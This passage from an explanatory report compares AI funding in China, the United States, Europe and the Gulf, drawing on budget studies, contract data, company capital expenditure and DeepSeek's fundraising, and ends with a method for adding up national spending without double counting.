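The non-military sum is about 12 to 39 billion yuan, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. The military estimate is much rougher. If all of the 308.8 billion yuan that the ministry did not attribute to any purpose was military, 60 per cent of it was for research and development, and up to 10 per cent of that research and development was for AI, defence added at most $2.7 billion. Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence that the total was a few billion dollars, but they were more confident that it was not tens of billions.

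Two months later, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit American research organisation, looked for Chinese government spending comparable with US federal spending. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, they applied the US government's budget definition, which counts a project as AI only if it does not belong mainly to another category such as robotics, and found $138 million in spending.

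| Chinese programme, 2018 | AI spending found by Colvin and colleagues | AI spending found by Acharya and Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | $32 million (1.0% of money examined) | $18–54 million (1.1–3.2%) |
| National Key R&D Programs | $24 million (0.7%) | $62–267 million (3–13%) |
| Megaprojects (large strategic technology projects) | $82 million | $131 million |
| Total | $138 million | $211–452 million |

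The largest disagreement is over the National Key R&D Programs, where Colvin and colleagues examined more funding but identified less AI spending. Their definition is also strict for American projects. The US budget estimate for 2020 included $654 million in the AI category and $319 million for AI-focused work in other categories.

Colvin and colleagues declined to estimate a national total because the foundation and the Key Programs account for only about 10 per cent of China's civilian research spending and may not be typical of the rest. Applying the two programmes' combined share of 0.85 per cent to the whole $60 billion, despite this limitation, gives about $0.5 billion. Estimates for 2018 therefore range from $0.5 billion to $5.7 billion, excluding military spending. Stanford HAI's later count puts US federal spending on AI at about $0.5 billion that year, so the evidence is consistent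 with either rough parity or a large Chinese lead.

These studies also allow a rough estimate of current spending. If research and development still makes up about half of China's science and technology budget, as it did in 2018, each percentage point of research and development spending that goes to AI is worth about $1 billion in 2026. Acharya and Arnold's shares would then put AI spending at $3 billion to $9 billion. The share has probably risen, since Boullenois and colleagues count 52 mentions of AI in the latest five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. But even a 20 per cent share would come to $20 billion, a fourteenth of American private investment in 2025.

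CSET later studied military spending again, this time by examining more than 18,300 public contracts. According to the South China Morning Post, CSET concluded that the Chinese military could be spending at least as much on AI as the American military. Contracts are firmer evidence than an unexplained remainder in a budget, but the published ones leave out secret purchases.

### Purchases, subsidies and tax relief

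A developer that sells AI products to a government gets revenue without giving up shares. Boullenois and colleagues report that Chinese government bodies and state-owned companies issued hundreds of tenders for projects involving large models in the first half of 2024. The contracts were worth more than 1.3 billion yuan ($180 million), over twice the total for all of 2023. A contract may also cover hardware and installation, however, so the model developer may receive only part of its value. Rules in force since January 2026 favour domestic products, which protects Chinese developers from foreign competition.

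Subsidies can be very important to a small company. CSET gives the example of iDeepWise, which won an AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash and 20 million yuan ($3 million) in research subsidies over three years. Huawei's venture capital arm invested in it the next year. No reliable national total exists for such awards. Listed companies disclose the grants they receive, but do not report AI grants separately. Tencent was among the largest recipients in 2024, along with carmakers, airlines and the pig farming company Muyuan. The average grant to a listed company fell that year for the first time since at least 2016.

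After a 2024 audit found fraudulent subsidy claims, local governments recovered or reallocated nearly 6 billion yuan of misused funds. That sum covers all industries, not just AI, but it is a reason to treat announced subsidies as an upper limit on useful support.

Some local governments also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented processing power. The advertised value of a voucher scheme is the most the government could spend, because unused vouchers cost it nothing. Tax relief is even harder to trace. A company that can deduct extra research costs from its taxable profit pays less tax, so the support appears as lower government revenue instead of spending. This relief helps profitable groups such as Tencent more immediately than loss-making start-ups, which owe little tax. None of the estimates of Chinese AI spending discussed here includes a figure for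 vouchers or tax relief.

### State banks and state telecom operators

China's central bank offers commercial banks cheap funds if they lend to favoured kinds of company. Boullenois and colleagues report that the quota for science and technology grew from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in early 2026. Outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology companies were 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). Neither figure measures how much AI companies borrowed in a given year, because both cover technology in general, the quota is a limit on lending, and the outstanding loans built up over years.

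In September 2025, China's three policy banks, which lend in support of government goals, were preparing a 500 billion yuan ($70 billion) financing programme. Caixin's *Beijing Bets on New Policy Tool to Bolster Emerging Sector Investment* (2025) lists eight target fields, including AI, farming, transport and industrial parks. The China Development Bank was to supply half the money. The Agricultural Development Bank was to supply another 150 billion yuan, largely for rural infrastructure, so AI's share is almost certainly far below the 500 billion yuan total.

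The banks' subsidiaries can buy shares in a project company, such as one that builds a data centre, or lend to it as shareholders, for terms of 10 to 20 years. Private companies are to receive 100 billion of the programme's 500 billion yuan. An AI developer would usually benefit indirectly, by renting capacity in the data centre. The central bank was to provide some of the funding at 2 per cent interest, one percentage point below the benchmark loan rate. If the full 500 billion yuan carried that discount, the saving would be 5 billion yuan ($0.7 billion) a year. That saving is a much better measure of the subsidy than the sum lent. Analysts at Huachuang Securities expected the programme to lead to at least 5 trillion yuan of investment, while Huatai Securities forecast 1.5 to 3 trillion yuan. Both forecasts depend on contributions from local governments that are short of money.

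State telecom operators also build data centres and rent out computing power. China Banking News cites a Renmin University forecast that the three operators and the largest technology companies would invest a combined 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. That figure mixes state companies with private ones such as Alibaba and Tencent. Colvin and colleagues group state-owned companies with businesses because they found no workable way to decide which of the state-owned companies' spending the government had caused.

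The largest reported sum is for planned data centres. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years, with China Mobile and China Telecom operating most of the sites. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) adds that the plan would rely partly on government debt and use at least 80 per cent domestic technology.

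Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of total investment when they published guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025. In a newer projection, reported in Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new direct* (2026), the state planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies.

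These are forecasts of total spending, public and private, so treating them as government budgets would be a serious mistake. The newer projection averages $118 billion a year. Lee cites an estimate by the investment firm Capital Group that capital expenditure by China's large technology companies will also be $118 billion in 2026. The exact match is a coincidence, but the two figures probably include much of the same money, and adding them would count it twice.

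### Federal spending in the United States

The US government publishes individual awards, which makes its AI spending easier to count. Stanford HAI found $20.4 billion in AI awards between 2013 and 2024. The total consisted of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $0.65 billion in Other Transaction Agreements, which let agencies buy research and prototypes outside the usual procurement rules.

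Little of this money pays for frontier models. The health department and the National Science Foundation each supplied about 40 per cent of grant money in 2024. The median grant over the whole period was $304,000, which would support a university project but be trivial to OpenAI. Contracts are more useful to companies than grants. The Department of Defense accounted for 74 per cent of the $810 million in contracts and Other Transaction Agreements in 2024.

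Stanford HAI compares the 12-year total for public spending with private investment in 2025 alone, which makes public spending look relatively larger than it was. In 2024, the federal government spent about $5.9 billion on AI, equal to about 5 per cent of the $109.9 billion in private investment.

Newer contract figures are higher. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion. This is a little under $3 billion a year, more than three times Stanford HAI's figure for contracts and similar agreements in 2024. Some of the difference must reflect growth, but the methods also differ. A keyword search counts a contract's full value even if AI is a small part of it, and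 misses AI work whose description doesn't use either term.

The same contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, almost thirteen times the sum obligated. Potential value is what the government could spend if it used every option and placed every permitted order. The Department of Defense accounted for 98.9 per cent of this potential value. ExecutiveGov puts the ten largest defence AI awards of the 2025 fiscal year at $38.3 billion. Its examples include a $10 billion software agreement between the Army and Palantir and a cybersecurity purchasing agreement. Such maximum values are a poor guide to how much an agency has bought, and they cover much ordinary software.

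The public counts also miss some defence spending. The federal contract database leaves out classified contracts, and contract data exclude the salaries of government staff who work on AI. AI can be a small part of a larger weapons or surveillance programme, and even American budget documents rarely separate AI research from related platforms, communications equipment and staff, as Acharya and Arnold note. The missing spending could be large compared with $5.9 billion, but only an enormous sum would change the comparison with private investment.

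Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* concludes that government-led AI funding in China likely exceeds federal and state funding in the United States. That is plausible if the Chinese total includes guidance funds and state companies. The estimates for research budgets alone are too uncertain to show which country spends more.

### European contracts

Stanford HAI reports $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in European countries between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Excluding grants, the United States spent $4.6 billion, about a quarter more than Europe. The full American total of $20.4 billion is more than five times the European figure, but more than three quarters of it is grants, which the European figure leaves out.

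Europe's apparent lead on this measure in 2024, about $1.25 billion against $0.81 billion for the United States, may not be real. Many European contracts are framework agreements, which set a maximum for purchases over several years, and Stanford HAI often has only that maximum. The American figures cover money that agencies have committed. Stanford HAI therefore presents the two regions separately, and these totals are not a sound basis for ranking them.

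### Gulf state money in American laboratories

The word "private" is most misleading for investment from the Gulf. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) describes MGX, an investment company that the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 launched in Abu Dhabi in 2024. The United Arab Emirates' national security adviser chairs MGX, which owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth backs MGX, which aims to manage more than $100 billion.

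MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and joined its $65 billion round in May. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in the company's $13 billion round in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM.

Databases generally record a funding round as a single sum. According to CSET, Crunchbase does not show how much each investor contributed, so CSET's figures for cross-border deals use the whole amount raised. Quid draws partly on Crunchbase data, so Anthropic's 2025 round would add $13 billion to the total for American private investment, regardless of how much came from Qatar.

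In practice, "private" investment describes the company that receives the money and how it raises it, so the investor can be a state. When state and private investors join the same funding round, the state's money therefore counts as private, as it does in China. An analyst would need to know the state investor's share to remove it, and companies seldom publish that.

The UAE looks like a minor investor because Quid assigns deals to countries by head office. Stanford HAI reports $4.2 billion of private investment in Emirati AI companies from 2013 to 2025, and the country is not among the top 15 for 2025. Yet the first fund of Abu Dhabi's MGX alone raised $49 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. The fund also has investors from North America, Asia and Europe, so the total is not all Emirati state money. It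 is also not all for AI laboratories, since the fund's holdings include TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Some Gulf investments became AI investments only later. Fortune (2026) reports that two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, invested in the rocket company SpaceX in 2022. SpaceX is now the parent of xAI, so the two companies own part of an AI laboratory through a deal that compilers of an AI investment database would have had no reason to record in 2022.

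No source shows how much of the $285.9 billion of American private investment in 2025 came from Gulf states. Direct Gulf investments would be part of the $70 billion or more that the OECD could not trace to American investors. Sovereign funds can also invest as limited partners in American venture capital funds, and that money may be counted as American.

Anthropic can spend Abu Dhabi's money on chips and engineers as easily as anyone else's, so that money belongs in an estimate of what American laboratories can afford, but not in an estimate of how much American private investors are willing to risk on AI. An analyst who removes state money from China's private investment total should also try to remove Gulf state money from the American one.

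## What technology companies spend on AI from their own money

Google and Meta pay for most of their AI work out of advertising profits, and Alibaba draws heavily on money from online shopping for its own. Databases such as Quid's leave this spending out because it involves no deal with an investor.

Google's parent, Alphabet, had capital expenditure of $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Caixin. That is more than three times the private investment that Quid recorded for all Chinese AI companies in 2025. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about half of Quid's 2025 figure for the whole United States.

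Chinese companies also spend their own money on AI, on a smaller scale. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the year to March 2026. Most of the increase over the previous year went into cloud computing and data centres.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may spend far more. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said in May that the company was discussing capital expenditure of up to $70 billion for the year, more than double its 2025 level. Much of the money was to come from its 2025 profit of about $50 billion, but even all of that profit would fall about $20 billion short of the maximum. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a summary of a study by the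 research firm Rhodium Group, reports that ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion in September from about 30 foreign and Chinese banks outside mainland China. ByteDance is not listed on a stock market, and outsiders have no published accounts to check these figures against.

ByteDance funds its AI with revenue from its other products. Its chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, according to Huxiu. Douyin, its Chinese video app, earns an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day from advertising.

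Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* reports the view of Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, that China's leading model developers are funded by their parent companies' cash flow rather than outside financing. If so, deal databases miss a larger share of AI spending in China than in the United States. The credit rating agency Moody's estimates that China's leading technology companies had capital expenditure of $65 billion in 2025, five times Quid's figure for private investment in China. Moody's forecasts that the six largest American spenders will spend more than $785 billion in 2026, but even that is less than three times American private investment in 2025.

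### What company accounts reveal about AI

Research and development expense, which includes researchers' pay and the cost of the computing power they use, reduces a company's profit for the year. Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for several years, and it reduces profit gradually, as depreciation. A company that buys $1 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years reports $1 billion of capital expenditure at once, then about $200 million of depreciation a year. If researchers use the chips, that depreciation is normally included in research and development expense, so adding the two measures over several years would count the chips twice.

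Research and development expense is the better guide to how much work goes into new technology, but companies usually report a single total for all fields. Alphabet's total includes phones and driverless cars, and Meta's includes virtual reality headsets. The total doesn't separate work on new AI models from work on choosing which advertisements to show. It also reflects differences in wages between countries.

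Capital expenditure gives a better idea of how much computing power a company will have in the next year or two. But it mixes AI chips with ordinary servers, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses. It doesn't show how much of the equipment will train models and how much will run them for customers. It also doesn't show where the equipment is, since an American company's data centre in Ireland counts the same as one in Texas.

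Some AI spending also falls outside capital expenditure. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026. Tencent recorded these under operating cash flow, and they were almost as large as its capital expenditure. American companies rent many of their data centres. The six largest have lease commitments of about $1.2 trillion, according to Caixin, including more than $820 billion for leases that have not yet begun.

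Alibaba now reports its AI laboratory and applications as a separate business, which gives a figure closer to the cost of developing models. In the third quarter of 2026, this business had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Its costs were therefore about 14.9 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion. At that pace they would come to $9 billion a year, nearly three quarters of what Quid recorded for all of China in 2025. Only part of this is research, since Alibaba also pays for the computing power behind its free Qwen app.

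### Rhodium's and Moody's estimates

In the Rhodium study, published in September 2026, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright expect Chinese capital expenditure on AI infrastructure to grow by 103 per cent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and by another 39 per cent in 2027. They estimate American data centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026 and conclude that China's build-out is 15 to 20 per cent of the American level.

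Rhodium describes its sample as 13 listed firms:

- the cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the three state telecom operators
- the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- four companies that run data centres

Huawei is not listed. ByteDance is not in the sample, yet Rhodium names its spending plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026, so the 932 billion yuan total must include that spending. ByteDance alone would account for half of the total if it spent the full $70 billion.

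Moody's reached similar figures for 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* lists Moody's yearly totals for Chinese companies.

| | Rhodium Group | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | $68 billion (worked back from growth) | $65 billion |
| China, 2026 | $139 billion | $140 billion |
| China, 2027 | $193 billion | $165 billion |
| United States, 2026 | about $800 billion | more than $785 billion |
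| China as a share of the United States, 2026 | 17% | 18% |
| Type of spending in China | AI infrastructure | All capital expenditure |

The Chinese totals for 2026 are almost identical, partly by coincidence. Moody's counts all capital expenditure by leading technology companies, which should make its total higher than Rhodium's for the same firms, but Rhodium also includes telecom operators and data centre companies. These differences seem roughly to cancel out. For the United States, Moody's adds up the spending of six companies, while Rhodium estimates data centre investment.

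The two studies disagree more about 2027. Moody's expects Chinese spending to grow by 18 per cent and American spending to approach $1 trillion, which would reduce Chinese spending as a share of American spending to between 16 and 17 per cent. Rhodium's higher forecast for China would raise that share to about 19 per cent, using the same American total. The gap in dollars would grow under either forecast.

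Both studies imply that American companies spend about six times as much as Chinese ones, a much smaller gap than the 23 to 1 ratio in private investment. The two kinds of spending are linked, however, because AI laboratories use much of the money they raise to rent computing power from the same large companies.

For 2025, Xiong and an earlier Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT both put the gap at about ten to one. Some of the apparent narrowing to six to one a year later may not be real, because the estimates for the two years probably use different definitions. If Chinese spending doubled while the ratio fell from ten to six, American spending grew by only about a fifth. That is hard to reconcile with the American companies' accounts. Combined free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion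 in the first half of 2026.

Rhodium also compares spending with revenue. Stan (2026), in *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, reports its finding that revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8 per cent of the year's capital expenditure. The calculation appears to be:

$10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue ÷ $139 billion in capital expenditure = 7.7%

Annual recurring revenue is a company's current rate of sales, projected over a year. ByteDance accounts for about $4 billion of the Chinese total, Alibaba for $2.4 billion, Moonshot for $1 billion, MiniMax for $0.8 billion and DeepSeek for $0.5 billion, according to Huxiu.

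The 8 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. The same calculation for the United States, with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, gives about 13 per cent of $800 billion. Including Google's models would raise the American figure, but American laboratories are also far from covering the cost of the build-out. The calculation also omits much of what data centres earn from other customers. Alibaba's cloud division sold 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) of AI-related products in the third quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, that is as much as Rhodium counts for all Chinese model developers combined.

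### Company results for 2026

Company reports can be used to check the forecasts. Caixin gives these figures for capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026. The dollar amounts for Tencent and Baidu are converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Capital expenditure, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | $44.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.9 billion |
| Meta | $31.1 billion |
| Alibaba | $10.0 billion (67.7 billion yuan) |
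| Tencent | $7.9 billion (52.8 billion yuan) |
| Baidu | $1.7 billion (11.4 billion yuan) |

The three American companies in the table spent 5.5 times as much as the three Chinese ones, which is close to the ratio in both studies. But the table leaves out Amazon and ByteDance.

*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital expenditure rose to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter, 527 per cent more than a year earlier. The increase is so large partly because Tencent had trouble getting AI chips in 2025. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), 60 per cent more than a year earlier but a quarter less than in the previous three months. Together they spent $19.7 billion, less than half of Alphabet's total for the second quarter.

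These results suggest that Rhodium's forecast for 2026 may be too low. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year. If Baidu keeps spending at its second-quarter rate and the other two spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the three will spend about 495 billion yuan ($74 billion) in 2026. That leaves $65 billion of Rhodium's total for all other companies, less than the $70 billion that ByteDance alone was considering spending. Either ByteDance is spending well below that figure, or Rhodium has excluded some spending that isn't for AI, or Chinese spending will exceed the forecast.

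Alibaba's accounts also show that reported profit can be a misleading measure of what a company can afford. Its net profit tripled in the third quarter to 64.5 billion yuan, but much of this came from gains in the value of its shares in other companies. Its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and free cash flow to turn positive after that. He also told analysts that Alibaba might reduce its long-term investment plan because of changing rules on access to computing power.

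### How DeepSeek paid for its models

DeepSeek became one of China's best-known AI laboratories without appearing in the venture capital totals or surveys of large technology companies. Its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015. High-Flyer trades shares using mathematical models and began building its own AI computing clusters years before the launch of ChatGPT. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) describes a first cluster of 1,100 chips that cost about 200 million yuan, and a second from 2021 of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that cost 1 billion yuan. By one count, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips in 2023.

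Liang set up DeepSeek that year and spoke to outside investors. Liang told Yu that venture capital firms need to sell their stakes eventually and want products quickly, but DeepSeek wanted to put research first. High-Flyer funded the company from its research budget instead. In a second interview, in July 2024, Liang had no plans to raise money, said that "the problem we are facing is never money", and named the embargo on advanced chips as the problem. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* also described the laboratory as fully funded by High-Flyer.

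DeepSeek had raised no money, so it fell below Quid's $1.5 million investment minimum. Surveys of hyperscalers would also have missed High-Flyer's clusters, because High-Flyer is not a cloud company. During these years DeepSeek started a price war among Chinese model developers, and in 2025 it released a model that surprised the industry. An analyst who relied on investment data would have had no warning of either event.

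In 2026 DeepSeek began to raise outside money. Profit's *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans for a first round of about 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang. The round closed in June. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) confirms the total, citing a regulatory filing by a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund also took part.

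Liang's contribution shows that the line between internal and external funding can be arbitrary. If Liang paid the full 20 billion yuan, 40 per cent of the round came from the founder and only about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) was new outside money. Liang's wealth comes from the businesses that had already been paying for DeepSeek, but this time the money bought shares, so a database could record it.

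DeepSeek started work on a second funding round within weeks. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that in July the company was seeking at least 10 billion yuan but suspended the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated that remarks from an investor meeting had spread online. *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) gives a target of 50 billion yuan. The round went ahead in October at $15.9 billion, more than either figure, according to Crunchbase data cited by Sacra.

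Deal records therefore show no investment in DeepSeek in 2025 and about $23 billion in 2026. Some of that increase is real expansion, since the two rounds raised roughly 150 times the cost of High-Flyer's second cluster. But DeepSeek's rise began several years before its first funding round.

The remarks that spread online came from an apparent transcript of Liang's meeting with first-round investors. Stan reports that it quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now." Bloomberg had not verified the document when Fan and Li wrote about it, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. If the transcript is genuine, Liang's view had changed greatly since 2024, when Liang saw chips as the only problem. But Liang was also asking for money, so had a reason to emphasise the need for it, and had not yet received most of the $23 billion.

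Other extracts translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* are less clear about money. Liang said DeepSeek could not pay for as much high-quality data labelling as American laboratories, because expert labelling costs as much in China as in the United States. Half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. But when an investor asked whether the new funding would help, Liang said the main obstacle was time, and DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand its labelling as fast as possible.

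### Whether Chinese developers are short of money

Four Chinese AI developers raised far more outside money in 2026 than in 2025, but the internal funding that the databases leave out was shrinking at the same time. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan in private capital in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), including stock market listings and later share sales, according to Huxiu. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

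The profits behind that cash flow also fell. Adjusted profit at Alibaba's e-commerce business dropped by 44 per cent in the year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Lee notes that in the following quarter the group's capital expenditure rose by 75 per cent while its net profit fell by 75 per cent. Alibaba then sold $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for AI. E-commerce profits recovered strongly in the third quarter, so the worst may be over.

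American companies have also used up most of their free cash, but they can borrow much more than Chinese companies can. The five that Rhodium studied raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, more than Rhodium forecast for all Chinese AI capital expenditure that year. American laboratories can also raise money on the stock market. Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed in November 2026, about three times what the four Chinese laboratories had raised from all sources by August.

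Independent Chinese laboratories have few sources of money besides selling shares, because they own little that a bank would accept as security and their sales bring in little cash. Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's fell from 25 to 18 per cent over the same period. State money goes mainly to hardware. Government funds and investment companies have supplied 47 per cent of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, according to Huxiu, while private investors provide most of the money for models and applications.

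That makes the laboratories dependent on investors' mood. The STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, fell by 43 per cent between late July and November 2026. DeepSeek completed its larger funding round in October, so the best-known laboratories could still raise money while shares were falling. Less famous ones may find it harder. Wright told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip shortages in the long run.

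However, there is good evidence that large Chinese companies are not short of money. They can borrow cheaply. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8 per cent in 2025, while the largest American cloud companies paid about 4.4 per cent on their long-term bonds. Moody's notes that Chinese cloud companies still hold more cash than debt, and they have hardly used the bond market. The country as a whole is not short of savings either. Rhodium estimates that even in 2027, AI will account for only 1.5 to 2 per cent of all investment in China.

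Tencent's spending also suggests that chips limit the largest companies more than money does. Tencent spent less in 2025 because it could not get enough chips, then increased its spending sixfold when supplies improved. Alibaba's possible cut to its investment plan is a response to rules on computing power, not to a lack of cash. Money is therefore more likely to be the main constraint for independent laboratories than for the technology groups.

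The two constraints also reinforce each other, because scarce chips cost more. Chinese cloud companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75 per cent of their capital expenditure on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs. On the Chinese second-hand marketplace Goofish, sellers have asked nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server, about eight times the American price. Domestic chips are an alternative, but in the DeepSeek transcript Liang estimates that it would take four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. The extra cost of computing power in China is probably part of the reason Liang described the largest models as unaffordable.

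## How to add up national AI spending without double counting

Private investment, guidance funds, public budgets and company spending each cover part of what a country spends on AI. The published figures overlap, cover different periods and define AI differently, so simply adding them gives a meaningless total. An analyst can get a usable estimate by working in this order:

1. Fix the year, the definition of AI and the meaning of "country".
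2. Convert totals that cover several years into yearly flows.
3. Use money that someone has handed over, not money promised.
4. Remove sums that appear more than once.
5. Choose exchange rates.
6. Report a range, along with the assumptions behind it.

Governments already face most of these problems when they measure research and development (R&D). The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* is the international guide to R&D statistics, and several of its rules also work for AI.

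### Definitions, years and borders

The choice of definition can change a total more than tenfold. AI Watch, a European Commission project, estimated that the European Union invested €12.7 billion to €16 billion in AI in 2020. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for 2023 at €257 billion, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Spending can't plausibly have grown that much in three years. The later estimate takes official figures for the whole economy, such as the pay of computing specialists and purchases of hardware, and multiplies each by an estimate of AI's share, drawn from patents, university courses and workforce statistics. Skills account for 41 per cent of the result, which also includes some spending on brands and product design.

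The EU's target was €20 billion a year by 2030. AI Watch estimated that the EU was still short of it in 2020. The newer study, *What gets measured gets managed*, put the 2023 total at almost thirteen times the target. The OECD's summary of that study describes the target as "largely met".

Either definition is defensible if the analyst applies it to every country. Comparing the €257 billion with America's $285.9 billion of private investment would make the EU look almost equal to the United States. Fonteneau and colleagues put spending on AI research and development alone at about €33 billion for the EU and €90 billion for the United States. They expect the first national estimates under a new international accounting standard by 2029 or 2030.

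The years also have to match. Alibaba's financial year ends in March, for example, so its 2026 accounts mostly describe 2025.

A country's total can cover activity inside its borders or the activity of its companies anywhere. The OECD's main measure of R&D counts research done inside a country's borders, including research that foreigners pay for, and excludes research that the country funds abroad. Under that rule, Google DeepMind's work in London counts as British, and data centres that Microsoft builds with the $17.5 billion it has pledged to India would count as Indian. Most capital expenditure figures instead cover a company's spending wherever it happens.

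### From announcements to yearly spending

Large national plans usually cover several years. Trivium China (2026) points out that China's 2 trillion yuan plan for data centres comes to about $60 billion a year, while American hyperscalers were set to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone. American plans also need to be converted to annual figures. The Stargate data centre venture, led by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. That is $20 billion to $100 billion a year, but Stanford HAI's timeline lists the project at $500 billion.

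Announced money may also arrive late or not at all. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would invest $100 billion in OpenAI. *One Dollar, Three Income Statements*, by The Boring Finance Guy, reports that Nvidia transferred $30 billion in February 2026. A 2025 total that included the announced $100 billion would have been far too high.

Analysts should leave guarantees out of spending totals because the guarantor may never have to pay. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project. Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI failed to.

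To avoid double counting, the OECD recommends that statisticians collect R&D figures from the organisation that does the work, not from the one that funds it. The organisation doing the work knows what it spent the money on and in which year.

### Counting each dollar once

Suppose an investor puts $100 into an AI laboratory. The laboratory pays $30 to its staff and $70 to a cloud company, which spends $50 of that on chips. Adding the investment, the cloud company's sales and the chip purchases gives $220, although the investor put in only $100.

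In some cases the investor also sells the chips. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which owes Oracle more than $300 billion for cloud services. Oracle is buying Nvidia chips to provide those services, so Nvidia can get its money back as sales. Companies in many industries lend to their customers or invest in them, as Fortune notes, but this practice, called circular financing, makes it easy to count the same money more than once.

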